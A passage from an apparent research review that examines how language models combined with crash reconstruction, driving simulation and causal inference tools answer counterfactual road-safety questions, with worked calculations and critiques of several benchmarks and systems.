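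For 1,000 of the what-if questions, Chembu and colleagues also constructed the path the car should have taken after the change, such as stopping for the red light. These reference paths came from a language model and a set of physical checks, because there is no recording of what the drivers would have done. WiseAD's paths were the closest to them, with an average distance of 2.0 m on the interventional questions and 1.6 m on the counterfactual ones, but it answered only 39% of the benchmark's questions correctly.

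## Language models combined with crash reconstruction and simulation

A language model can read a crash report, but it is unreliable at inferring the conditions the report leaves out. Davis's reconstruction program infers those conditions systematically, but someone first has to read the report and enter inputs such as the skid length and the friction. If the two were combined, the language model could extract those inputs from the report and the program could infer the missing conditions.

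For the invented crash, a language model would read the police report and list each useful fact with a range, such as a skid mark of 18 to 22 m. It would also propose the relevant variables and the alternatives to test, and an analyst would approve or revise them. A program would then find the speeds and reaction times that fit the evidence and re-run the encounter with one change. Finally, the language model would explain the result in plain words.

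| Step | Done by | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts, each with a range | language model | extraction exists, ranges are a proposal |
| Propose variables and alternatives | language model, with an analyst's approval | models can draw causal graphs from news text, use on crash reports is a proposal |
| Infer the hidden conditions | equations or simulator | Davis's program, with facts entered by hand |
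| Re-run with one change | equations or simulator | common in tests of driver assistance and automated cars |
| Explain the result | language model | models write explanations, checking them against the program's output is a proposal |

CrashAgent, which changes a driver's behaviour in a simulator to check who was responsible, already joins some of these steps.

### Finding the right recording

*Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the reading step on 277 US crashes in which a car hit the back of another that was slowing down. The system has two *agents*, each a language model with its own instructions. The first, Claude 3.7, reads a diagram of the scene and a text version of the coded fields, and writes an account of the crash. The second reads that account and the data from the cars' event data recorders. It must identify which car struck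 the other, and choose the recording from each that best shows the seconds before the first impact. The researchers tried DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second agent.

In 238 of the crashes, each impact had a single recording and the input stated which recording went with which impact, so a simple lookup could have found the right one. The other 39 were harder because one impact had several recordings, some overlapping or inconsistent.

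The researchers ran every crash five times with each of the three models, and all 4,155 runs were correct. Two traffic safety researchers without formal training in reconstruction analysed the 39 harder crashes. They were right in 72 of 78 attempts (92%), and all their errors were in choosing the recording. They took about six and a half minutes per crash, while the system took 23 to 44 seconds.

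The reference answers for the harder crashes came from the same two researchers, who agreed on them after another language model had flagged possible mistakes. The comparison therefore shows that the system matched the researchers' final answers more often than their own first attempts did. A certified crash reconstructionist might have disagreed with both the system and the researchers.

The second agent's instructions include five rules, such as discarding recordings unrelated to the crash and writing "No Record" when a car has none. In a further test on the 39 crashes, the models made four errors in 1,170 runs with the rules, an accuracy of 99.7%. Without the rules, accuracy fell to 96.5%. All the errors came from five crashes.

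In one of these five, a Honda hit the back of a Toyota that was slowing down, apparently to turn left, and the Toyota then collided with an oncoming Hyundai. The crash database linked two of the Toyota's six recordings to the first impact. One shows the car slowing smoothly from 24 to 3 km/h. The other shows its speed rising to 31 km/h, probably because the Honda had already hit it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong recording for the Toyota in all ten runs without the rules and the right one in all ten runs with them.

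Such a mistake would make any simulation of the crash inaccurate. The Honda was travelling at 64 km/h, so it was closing on the Toyota at about 61 km/h. A simulation based on the later recording would use a closing speed of 33 km/h.

A correct choice can also come with a doubtful explanation. In one run, the model chose the right recording but attributed the Toyota's sharp steering to the collision, whereas Xu and colleagues think the driver was starting the left turn. An analyst who checked only the choice of recording would miss the doubtful explanation.

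The system does not estimate reaction times or what would have happened if the Honda's driver had braked earlier. Its output could be the starting point for such a counterfactual analysis, but so far only for one type of crash.

### A misread skid mark

Extraction errors matter because equations carry them through to the answer. Suppose a car on a road with a 60 km/h limit skids to a complete stop, leaving a mark 20 m long. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, its speed at the start of the skid was

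√(2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 20) = 16.6 m/s,

or about 60 km/h. If the language model misreads the length as 24 m, the same formula gives about 65 km/h, and a lawful driver becomes a speeder.

The error can also reverse the counterfactual answer. Suppose the car hit a pedestrian 19 m along the mark. The driver was going 60 km/h, which was the limit, so obeying the limit would have changed nothing. But with the misread length, the program compares a speed of 65 km/h with the limit. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the slower car would have started braking about 21 m before the pedestrian and needed only 20 m to stop. The analyst would wrongly conclude that speeding caused the collision.

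Giving each measurement a range accounts for errors in measuring a skid mark, but not for errors in reading the report. Davis allowed for an error of about 10% in skid mark lengths. For the true length of 20 m, that gives speeds from 57 to 63 km/h, so the driver may or may not have been speeding. For the misread length of 24 m, it gives 62 to 69 km/h, which is entirely above the limit.

One safeguard is to make the model quote the source line for each number so that a person can check it. Repeating the extraction with the same model is a weaker safeguard, since Gemini failed in the same way ten times on the Toyota. Grok 3 mini was right every time on that crash, even without the rules, so comparing the two models' answers would have revealed a problem. It could also help to produce a set of possible readings with a guaranteed probability of including the correct one.

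Other evidence might also expose the mistake. A mark of 24 m implies that the car hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h, while the true length implies 13 km/h. If Davis's throw equation holds at such low speeds, the pedestrian should have landed nearly 8 m away at the higher speed and about 2 m away at the lower one. A program that uses both the mark length and the throw distance can flag the conflict, whereas a language model that goes straight from the report to a verdict might not compare them.

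### Drawing a causal graph from text

The equations also need the right variables, some of which may appear only in the narrative. *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to build *causal graphs* from text. Each point in the graph is an event or condition, and arrows run from causes to effects. The model draws an arrow wherever the text states a causal link, and can add hidden causes of its own. To answer a counterfactual question, it estimates a value for each hidden cause, changes one variable and predicts the variables that depend on it.

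Gendron and colleagues tried this on news about the price of oil. For an article on how the pandemic and the oil price affected Malaysia's economy, they asked what would have happened if the pandemic had been mild and the government had not changed. GPT-4o predicted a stock index of 1,580 and LLaMA-3.1 predicted 1,500, compared with the actual 1,281. Nobody can check these predictions, and the researchers present them only as an illustration.

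The researchers also used counterfactual questions from CLadder, which have known answers. GPT-4o's graphs needed fewer than one correction on average to match the true ones, but only 52% of its yes-or-no answers were right. When the researchers supplied the true graph, its accuracy rose to 61%. They conclude that the main weakness is prediction, the step of working out a variable from its causes.

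In one question, a high salary required either drinking coffee or another factor. GPT-4o had the right graph but answered wrongly because it treated both as necessary. A program with the right equation would not make this mistake, but a language model that misread "or" as "and" could write the mistake into the equation, where a reviewer would have to spot it.

These results provide little evidence about abduction, because the CLadder questions include the value of the hidden factor. Vashishtha and colleagues did hide a number, and found that models often failed to infer it. The two studies support giving both steps to a program. However, the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones score much higher on CLadder, perhaps partly by using patterns in the questions.

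A causal graph drawn from a police narrative would also show the officer's opinions about the cause as arrows, and it could omit causes the officer left out. An analyst should therefore treat the graph as suggestions, and look for missing variables as well as wrong arrows.

### Turning a report into a simulation

In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) use a language model to set up crashes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their system takes a US crash report and retrieves a map of the site. Gemini 3 Flash then works backwards from the reported speeds, directions and events to estimate where each car started. If a starting point is off the road or a car faces the wrong way, the system reports the error to the model and prompts it again.

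Of 100 randomly chosen reports, the system rejected 35 while preparing the maps, mostly because of bridges or tunnels, missing information or inconsistent locations. Another 13 did not produce a collision in the simulator, which left 52. To count as a match, the simulated crash had to be within 5 m of the reported place. The cars also had to be travelling in the reported directions and hit each other at roughly the reported points.

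These checks show that a simulation resembles the report, but not that it reproduces what the drivers did. The system makes the crash location each car's destination, so a collision there results partly from the setup. Many combinations of starting point, speed and braking could pass the same checks. Salsabil and Elbaum need only one of them, because they want realistic situations for testing automated cars. Someone asking whether the crash would have happened at a lower speed would need the full range of combinations that fit the evidence, as in Davis's program.

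### Changing one thing in a recorded event

*Counterfactual simulation* means re-running a recorded or reconstructed event in a simulator with one element changed. Before a new braking system is in any car on the road, engineers use counterfactual simulation to estimate how many crashes it would prevent. They compare the event without the system (the *baseline*) to the same event with the system added (the *treatment*) (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024, *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*).

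The engineer also has to decide how other road users would respond to the change. The simplest choice is to assume they would do what they did originally. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, took typical speeds and distances from reconstructed crashes and put Baidu's Apollo driving system in control of the car behind. The car in front followed a set path whatever Apollo did. This is reasonable in a rear-end crash because, as Wu and colleagues note, the car in front mostly behaves independently of the one behind. It would be less reasonable if the change affected the car in front.

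Waymo's test drives are a case in which other road users would respond to what the car did. In 2019 its automated cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators who could take over. When an operator took over, a recording could show what happened next but not what the car would have done by itself. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo estimated this.

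The baseline is the recorded drive, in which the operator took over, and the simulation removes that takeover. The simulator starts just before the takeover and feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software. It then compares the simulated car's path with the recorded positions of other road users. If they never overlap, Waymo counts no contact.

An overlap in simulation might not mean a real collision. In one hypothetical example, the automated car slows for a pedestrian beside a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down. If the simulated car slows while the car behind keeps its recorded speed, the two will appear to collide, although a real driver would probably have braked.

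When paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movements with movements from a model of how people avoid collisions. The modeled road user brakes or swerves after a delay, within realistic limits. More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Waymo reported 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones, none of which was expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

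Waymo's model gives one response to each situation, whereas real drivers' responses vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reaction time can determine whether a simulated collision happens, but they chose single responses for simplicity.

Waymo did not use the model's evasive response in one case, where another car was driving the wrong way towards the automated car late at night. In the simulation, the automated car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). Waymo assumed that the other driver would not react, because the driving suggested that he or she was impaired or very tired. This is a form of abduction, since it infers the driver's condition from the driver's actions. A standard attentive driver might have braked or swerved, making the collision milder or avoiding it.

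### Which driver to simulate

The choice of driver model also matters when the simulated driver is the benchmark. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, describes two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide which crashes a human could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with a model's and kept the other car on its original path.

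The first model starts to respond when the other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the risk.

| Driver | Typical start of braking | Crashes in the 38 events |
|---|---|---|
| Original human drivers | as recorded | 0 |
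| First model | 0.5 s later than the human | 3 |
| Second model | 0.7 s earlier than the human | 0 |
| No response at all | never | 24 |

In three of the events, one official model would suggest that a careful driver could not have avoided a crash, while the other would suggest that the driver could have. Olleja and colleagues think the first model reacts too slowly when a car cuts in quickly and the second is too sensitive to small movements.

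The driver model matters less when the change doesn't depend on a driver. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017), a study of driver behaviour models, re-ran 34 rear-end crashes with two safety systems.

The share of crashes that a collision warning prevented varied greatly with the kind of driver model, because a warning works only if the driver responds to it. The estimated benefit of automatic braking hardly changed, because it does not depend on the driver's response.

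In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, gives the car's speed as 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The girl reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, whereas a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

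In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this comparison seems to begin only when the child becomes visible. He argues that a careful driver would already have been more cautious around children and double-parked cars at school drop-off time.

A rough calculation, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7 and full braking as soon as the driver reacts, shows how much this matters. A driver who approaches at 17 mph and hits the girl at 14 mph has braked for only 1.4 m. At 12 mph, the same driver with the same reaction time would have travelled 2.2 m less for each second taken to react, leaving that much more room to brake. Stopping from 12 mph takes 2.1 m, so the car would have stopped in time if the driver took longer than about a third of a second to react, as nearly everyone does. Whether a careful driver would have slowed to 12 mph is a judgment about good driving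 and can't be calculated from these equations.

### Compared with asking the model directly

A language model asked directly about the invented crash might base its answer on an unstated reaction time, whereas a program needs an explicit range of reaction times, which anyone can see and change.

The program's answer can still be wrong if the analyst omits a relevant fact. Suppose a roadside camera could see the pedestrian when the car was 50 m away, but a parked van hid him from the driver until the car was 40 m away. Including the van lowers the probability that the car would have stopped, had it been travelling at the lower speed, from the 47% calculated earlier to 29%. If the analyst leaves the van out and the program samples 10,000 possible histories, it will still report about 47%, with a margin of error of only about one percentage point. That margin covers only sampling error, so it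 doesn't include the error caused by using the wrong distance.

Some omissions matter less. The maps in TRACE are flat, for example, because conversion to CARLA's format removes slopes. If the road in the invented crash ran downhill at 5%, the correct probability would be 44% instead of 47%. An analyst can find this by changing one input and rerunning the program. They could also edit the report and ask a language model again, but the wording of the edit might also affect the answer.

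Physical tests can correct some errors in a simulation. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues, 2019) combines the numbers of crashes that a system avoids and fails to avoid in simulation with the results of track tests, which can carry more weight. Suppose a system avoids six of ten simulated crashes and all five collisions in track tests. If each test counts as two simulated crashes, the estimated chance of avoiding a crash rises from about 61% to 81%. But these tests use dummies and no human driver, so they can't show how a person would have reacted.

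None of these studies compares a language model combined with reconstruction or simulation against the model's direct answers on real crashes whose counterfactual outcomes are known. The closest comparison is Gendron and colleagues' test on CLadder questions, in which GPT-4 scored 60% when asked directly. When it used a causal graph and worked in separate steps, but still did the calculations itself, it scored 51% on the roughly two thirds of questions it could process. Dividing the work into steps therefore may not help unless a program does the calculations.

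The distinction between asking a language model directly and combining it with a simulation is becoming less clear, because newer models can write and run code. A model asked directly might produce the right braking equations and use them correctly. This may be all an analyst needs for a question that states every number. When facts are missing, someone still has to check which reaction times the code allows, when the counterfactual scenario departs from the actual events, and whether other road users respond.

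Explicit assumptions also help only if other people can see them. Waymo's post about the Santa Monica crash gives the two impact speeds but not the video or the inputs to its driver model, so readers can't re-run the comparison. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, calls on Waymo to release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

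## Language models combined with estimation of policy effects

To find out whether speed cameras make its streets safer, a city needs to estimate their average effect across many roads, which it cannot do by reconstructing a single crash. This requires defining the treatment, the outcome and the population of roads, identifying other factors that affect both camera placement and crashes, choosing a fair comparison, running the calculation and reporting its assumptions. Language models can now attempt all of these steps, but they are much better at some than at others, and a mistake in an early step is usually not visible in the final estimate.

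### Stating the question and proposing a graph

The question "Do speed cameras make streets safer?" doesn't specify a treatment, outcome or population. The treatment could be installing a camera or starting to issue fines. The outcome could be all collisions or only those with injuries, and the population could be streets that already have cameras or those next in line to get them. A language model can point out these gaps and suggest a more precise question, such as how cameras affect injury collisions within 200 m in the year after fines begin. Published studies can also need their questions clarified, as the greenery study by Sun and colleagues did.

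The next step is to build a causal graph. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) queries a language model about two variables at a time. The possible answers are that the first causes the second, that the second causes the first, that there is no causal relationship, or that the answer is unknown. For cameras and crashes, the first two answers are both true, because engineers put cameras where crashes have happened and the cameras affect later crashes. The question has a single answer only after the analyst separates crashes before the camera was installed from crashes after it.

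The reasons a model gives for an arrow in a causal graph also need checking. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) includes a graph of crash severity written as short causal statements. One statement is that light and weather affect severity, and the reason given is that daylight and clear weather "are generally associated with lower crash severity". This reason is only an association, although the arrow may well be right.

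### How teLLMe answers a typed question

*teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (Li and Ortiz, 2026) describes a system that combines all these steps for dashboard camera data. Its language model mainly translates the user's question into a form that ordinary statistical programs can use.

The system starts from an *event table*. Li and Ortiz divide annotated dashcam recordings into fixed-length windows and give each window a row listing the weather, scene type, traffic density, time of day, and whether it was a weekday and a peak hour. They drop windows with missing labels and limit extreme values. Because some combinations of weather and scene are rare, their main analyses use a sample that balances them, so the averages describe that sample rather than ordinary driving.

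The PC algorithm then learns a causal graph from the table. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between two variables if they are unrelated once some of the others are held fixed. Logical rules turn the remaining lines into arrows. Li and Ortiz can also forbid impossible arrows, such as one from traffic density to weather.

To test the graph's stability, the system draws 20 new samples from the rows, with replacement, and runs the algorithm on each. An arrow that appears in 18 of the 20 graphs has a stability score of 0.9. The score shows how much an arrow depends on which rows were drawn, but it can't reveal a missing confounder. If the table omits a common cause of two variables, all 20 samples omit it too, and a false arrow between the two variables could score 1.

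When a user types a question, the language model receives it along with a list of the variables and their allowed values. It has to return a query in a fixed format. For a question about rain at urban intersections during peak hours, the query contains:

| Part of the query | Content |
|---|---|
| Treatment | weather |
| Values to compare | rainy and clear |
| Outcome | traffic density |
| Filters | urban intersections, peak hours |

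A program rejects the query if it contains an unknown variable, a value of the wrong type or a category that does not exist, which prevents the model from using invented columns. The user still has to read the query to check that it matches the intended question, because the program would accept a valid query in which the model added the peak-hour filter when the user meant all hours.

The system next picks an adjustment set. From a list of candidates, it keeps variables with an arrow into the treatment or the outcome and leaves out consequences of the treatment. It then fits a linear regression,

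Y = α + βT + γZ + ε,

where Z is the adjustment set and β is the estimated effect. A causal inference library called DoWhy produces a second estimate, but it uses the same adjustment set and also linear regression, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

The user receives a *Causal Card*, which lists the query, the estimate with its confidence interval, the number of windows in each group and the main caveats. It also shows whether the graph has a direct arrow from treatment to outcome and how stable that arrow is. A short explanation in plain language follows. This openness is the system's best feature, and it lets readers find the problems in the two published examples.

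### Rain and rush hour

| | Rain at urban intersections | Peak hour on highways |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | rainy and clear, in peak hours | peak and off-peak, in clear weather |
| Adjustment set | time of day, total objects | time of day, weather, total objects |
| Estimated effect on traffic density | −0.036 | +0.024 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.047 to −0.024 | 0.014 to 0.034 |
| Windows | 1,840 rainy, 7,681 clear | 4,268 peak, 6,154 off-peak |
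| Direct arrow in the graph | none | none |

The units of traffic density are unclear. Li and Ortiz define it as detected vehicles per minute, but the values in the peak-hour example run from 0 to 1, so a traffic engineer can't convert an effect of 0.036 into a number of vehicles.

Adjusting for total objects is a more serious problem. Li and Ortiz do not define this variable, but a count of everything detected in a window would include the vehicles, which are the outcome. If the number of other objects never changed, the number of vehicles would equal the total minus a constant, and the estimated effect of rain would be zero no matter how many drivers it kept at home.

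In reality, other objects vary too, so the regression still captures some of the effect but distorts it. Suppose that vehicles and other objects vary independently within each kind of weather, and that vehicles account for 80% of the variance in the total. The regression then estimates the effect as the change in vehicles minus 80% of the change in the total.

| True effect of rain on vehicles | True effect of rain on other objects | Estimate after adjusting for the total |
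|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −4 | −2 | +0.8 |
| 0 | −2 | +1.6 |

In the second row, rain removes four vehicles and two pedestrians from a typical window, yet the estimate suggests that rain adds vehicles. In the third, rain has no effect on vehicles, but the adjustment produces an apparent one. The system's rule against adjusting for consequences of the treatment should have excluded total objects, since rain plausibly changes that number. However, the rule relies on the learned graph, so a missing or reversed arrow can lead the system to adjust for a variable it should exclude, without warning.

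In the peak-hour example, the adjustment set also includes time of day, which largely determines the treatment. The meaning of the estimate depends on how finely the table divides the day.

| Time-of-day variable | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|
| Single hours, with the same peak hours every day | nothing, because no hour contains both peak and off-peak windows |
| Single hours, with peak hours only on weekdays | weekdays and weekends at the same hour |
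| Broad periods such as day and night | peak and off-peak windows within the same period |

The first case is a complete failure of overlap, although some regression programs would still report an estimate. The median density was 0.50 in peak hours and 0.35 at other times, a gap of 0.15, but the adjusted effect is only 0.024. Medians and means can differ, but one would expect a drop this large after adjusting for variables that partly contain the treatment and the outcome. Adjusting for weather has no effect here because every window in the comparison has clear weather.

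The peak-hour question also leaves the intervention unclear, because nobody can change the time of day. An agency that wants to know how much busier highways are at peak times needs only the raw difference. If it wants to know the effect of staggering office hours, the treatment is a change in working hours, which the table does not record.

Both examples report a non-zero effect although the graph has no direct arrow. Both can be true, because a treatment can act through another variable. But in the rain example, total objects is the only variable in the analysis through which rain could plausibly act, and the regression holds it fixed. If rain acted only through that variable, the estimate should be close to zero, yet the confidence interval excludes zero. The algorithm may have missed a weak arrow, or the adjustment may have created an association, as in the third row of the toy example.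 Rain on the windscreen might also hide some vehicles from the camera.

The peak-hour arrow may be missing for a simpler reason. If time of day determines whether it is a peak hour, the peak-hour label adds no information about density beyond what time of day provides. The PC algorithm would then remove the line between the label and density even if traffic doubled at 8 a.m.

Li and Ortiz present teLLMe as a tool for generating hypotheses, not as a source of definitive causal claims. They acknowledge that dashcam footage doesn't show drivers' intentions, road surface conditions or the severity of the weather. The system treats windows as independent, although traffic in one window affects the next, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Li and Ortiz have not tested the cards with practitioners.

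They also found that ignoring the graph sometimes gave larger estimated effects and narrower intervals, which they attribute to too little adjustment. The same pattern would appear if the graph had led the system to adjust away part of the real effect. Near misses are hard to derive from the video, and neither example is about crashes. To study speed cameras, a city would need a different table, with crash counts for each street before and after the cameras were installed.

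### Choosing a study design

Even with the right table, the city has to decide which streets to compare. Social scientists commonly use five designs.

| Design | Comparison | Example with speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | the change over time in a treated group and in an untreated group | streets with and without cameras, before and after |
| Instrumental variables | groups that differ in something that affects the outcome only through the treatment | towns that won or lost a lottery for camera funding |
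| Regression discontinuity | cases just above and just below a cut-off | streets that narrowly qualified or narrowly failed to qualify for a camera |
| Synthetic control | a treated place and a weighted mix of untreated places | one city with cameras and a mix of cities without them |
| Propensity score matching | treated and untreated cases that were equally likely to get the treatment | pairs of similar streets, one with a camera |

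*Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to study automated enforcement in New York City. Suppose collisions fell from 100 to 70 on streets with cameras and from 100 to 90 on other streets. The estimated effect of the cameras is the extra fall of 20. This estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that collisions in both groups would have changed equally without cameras. If the city chose its camera streets after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean would make this assumption false.

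*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can choose such designs. The test is built from 744 peer-reviewed social science studies in nine policy domains, such as public health, education and employment. The model receives the policy's name, aim, region and dates and a description of the dataset, but no data or causal graph. It must pick one of the five designs, specify the treatment, outcome, controls and comparison groups, and predict the direction of the effect.

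Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each answer with the design in the published study. The choice of design, the treatment variable and the groups are worth 10 points each, the controls and the outcome 5 each, and the reasoning and explanation 5 together. Shi and colleagues rescale the 45-point total to run from 0 to 1. Since models may have memorized older studies, the main test uses only the 74 studies published in 2025.

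GPT-5.1 had the highest score of the models working without assistance, 0.578. It scored 0.746 on the older studies.

| GPT-5.1's scores | Older studies | 2025 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of design | 0.529 | 0.493 |
| Treatment variable | 0.828 | 0.656 |
| Comparison groups | 0.726 | 0.535 |
| Controls | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| Outcome | 0.924 | 0.658 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that the model had seen the older studies in training. If so, its near-perfect controls for those studies came mostly from memory, which would not help a city with a new camera programme.

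Of the 74 studies from 2025, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a program that always chose that design would be right 57% of the time. No unassisted model scored above 54% at choosing a design. The marking is strict, however, because a policy can allow more than one defensible design and only the published one earns points.

Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system of language model agents that propose a theory, choose a design, write code and criticise the result. It raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665. How much it improved the choice of design is unclear, because the paper reports two accuracies for the same system: 51.5% in the main results and 70% (52 of 74) in a detailed breakdown of its answers. The most common mistake in that breakdown was choosing instrumental variables for a study that had used difference-in-differences. Models also gave plausible but false explanations of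 how a policy worked, even after choosing the right design.

STRIDES tests its designs on data that one agent simulates with an effect matching the team's hypothesis. Another agent then looks for problems such as a violation of parallel trends. Testing on simulated data can show that the code works, but not whether camera streets and other streets would have followed the same trend without the cameras. Shi and colleagues report three new errors in which the simulated data artificially supported the wrong method.

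InterveneBench applies only partly to road policy. Evaluating a camera programme raises the same basic questions about groups, timing and controls, so the models' weaknesses on those questions are reason for caution. But transport is not one of the benchmark's nine domains, and its five designs don't include the empirical Bayes method, which engineers use when an agency has picked its worst sites. A model therefore could not give that answer even when it was correct. The benchmark also does not score numerical estimates, so a model could choose a good design and still produce a wrong crash modification factor.

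In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave GPT-5.3 real data and asked for both a research design and an estimate. The 174 questions come from political science papers and textbooks. The model named the right type of design in 81% of cases but got every part of the design right in only 38%. It left out necessary controls 42 times and included harmful ones, such as variables affected by the treatment, 10 times. In 24 cases it treated an observational study as a randomised trial, apparently because the question used the word "assignment".

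The 38% score reflects strict grading, since 28 of the failures involved a technical label for the kind of average in a regression discontinuity design. Ignoring that label would raise the score to at most 54%. The estimates were better than the designs, with 83% falling inside the reference confidence interval. That may not hold for road data, where confounding can be strong enough to reverse an estimated effect, as it was for speed limits on German motorways.

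### Running the analysis

Code that runs can still give the wrong answer. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) checked 426 analyses that language models had written and that ran without errors. In 15.5% of them, the estimate was missing or differed from the reference by more than 50%. With a 10% threshold, the share rose to 27.2%.

In a second test, nine models had to commit to a design before writing the code. Both the estimate and the standard error were correct in 15.0% of runs. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the reference design and details such as how to calculate the standard error, the share rose to 51.5%, though nearly half of the runs still failed.

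The models had one attempt and could not correct their code, so an agent that can debug its own work would probably do better. Claude models helped build the reference designs and did best when given them. When the two Claude models are excluded, the success rate rose from 9.3% without the designs to 39.4% with them.

One remedy is to leave the calculation to tested code. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Netflix. A person writes the analysis plan, including the treatment, outcome and possible confounders. A language model fills in a standard notebook that runs established statistical methods, then reviews the results for problems such as poor overlap.

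In one case, Netflix wanted to know whether using a new type of entertainment made customers more likely to keep subscribing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the plan, ran a linear regression and wrote a polished report. Within the workflow, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. The workflow showed that most customers had almost no chance of using the new product, so comparing them with its early fans relied on extrapolation. Customers whose estimated probability of using the product was below 10% or above 90% were therefore dropped. Nobody knows the true effect, and the new estimate applies only to the remaining customers.

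Chou and colleagues also tested the workflow on data from a job-training programme whose effect had been measured in a randomised experiment. They replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and disguised the data so that the model could not recall the answer. The workflow's median error was 19% with one survey and 52% with the other. For the second survey, the reviewing step withheld approval in all but one run because overlap was very poor. In teLLMe's highway example, the same overlap check would compare the probability of "peak hour" across times of day. Values near 0% or 100% would reveal poor overlap before anyone read the estimate.

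### Countermeasures from crash narratives

Engineers also have to decide what to build at a particular intersection. *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models* (Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) examines 312 fatal and serious-injury crashes at 115 intersections in two Florida counties. Its system uses *retrieval*, finding relevant records and adding them to the language model's prompt.

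In one example from the study, the form records only an angle crash at a junction with signals. According to the officer's narrative, a driver turning left on a flashing yellow arrow failed to yield to a car with a green light. A signal that lets drivers turn left only on a green arrow addresses that conflict but would not help if a driver had run a red light. Uddin and colleagues also used the narratives to correct crashes that the form had misclassified or listed as "Other".

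For a new junction, the system finds earlier junctions with similar crashes and collects the countermeasures listed for them. It also supplies statistics on which countermeasures are usually listed with which crash features, and how many countermeasures that kind of junction usually has. GPT-4o mini then identifies how the crashes happened and selects countermeasures that address them. A final step removes any countermeasure that does not closely match an approved list.

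The system recommended 3.91 countermeasures per junction on average, of which 3.14 matched the reference list. Its precision was 82% and its recall 85%. The best alternative, which combined several methods, had a precision of 61% and a recall of 80%. But the alternatives each recommended five measures, while the reference lists averaged only 3.86. Without guidance on how many measures to choose, the language model's precision fell to 63%. Much of its lead in precision therefore came from that guidance.

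Uddin and colleagues also compiled the reference lists themselves, by reading the crash reports with help from GPT-5.5 and choosing treatments from federal sources, so the lists don't record what the counties built or whether it worked. A match therefore means that the system made the same choice as the researchers. Removing the statistics that link crash features to countermeasures lowered the system's F1 score the most, from 82% to 65%, which suggests that the system succeeds largely by learning how the researchers usually match treatments to crashes. That could save engineers time if the researchers' choices are sound, but it is not evidence that a recommended measure would prevent crashes.

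At one junction in the study, five crashes over five years involved a driver who failed to yield while turning left on a flashing yellow arrow. The study recommends allowing left turns only on a green arrow, with a crash modification factor of 0.239 for left-turn crashes. Multiplying the five crashes by this factor gives an estimate of 1.2 crashes over the next five years, or 3.8 prevented.

Regression to the mean probably makes this too optimistic. Suppose similar junctions average two such crashes in five years, and the empirical Bayes method gives equal weight to that average and to the junction's own record. Without the change, the expected number of crashes is then 3.5, of which the change would prevent about 2.7.

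The study also recommends red-light cameras there, with a factor of 0.82 for left-turn crashes. After the signal change, only about 0.8 left-turn crashes would remain, so the cameras would prevent at most another 0.15 or so. They might also increase rear-end crashes, as they did in Scottsdale. An engineer would also have to check that these factors suit the junction's traffic and layout, and Uddin and colleagues leave traffic volume and road geometry to future work.

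## How to validate an answer that cannot be observed

No record shows how a crash would have turned out at a lower speed, or how many crashes a junction would have had under its old signal. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of AEB Effectiveness Using Counterfactual Simulations of SHRP2 Naturalistic Crashes* that prevented crashes rarely appear in any data except naturalistic driving studies, which record people's everyday driving. Even in those studies, a video of a near miss does not show what would have happened if the driver had braked later.

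Nobody can directly verify a model's counterfactual answer about a real crash. All the available checks are indirect, such as testing whether the same method works on crashes where the answer is known.

### Crashes with known answers

A simulator can run the same crash scenario twice with the same reaction time, once at 70 km/h and once at 60 km/h. A researcher can show the language model a report of only the first run, without the reaction time, ask what would have happened at 60 km/h, and compare its answer with the second run.

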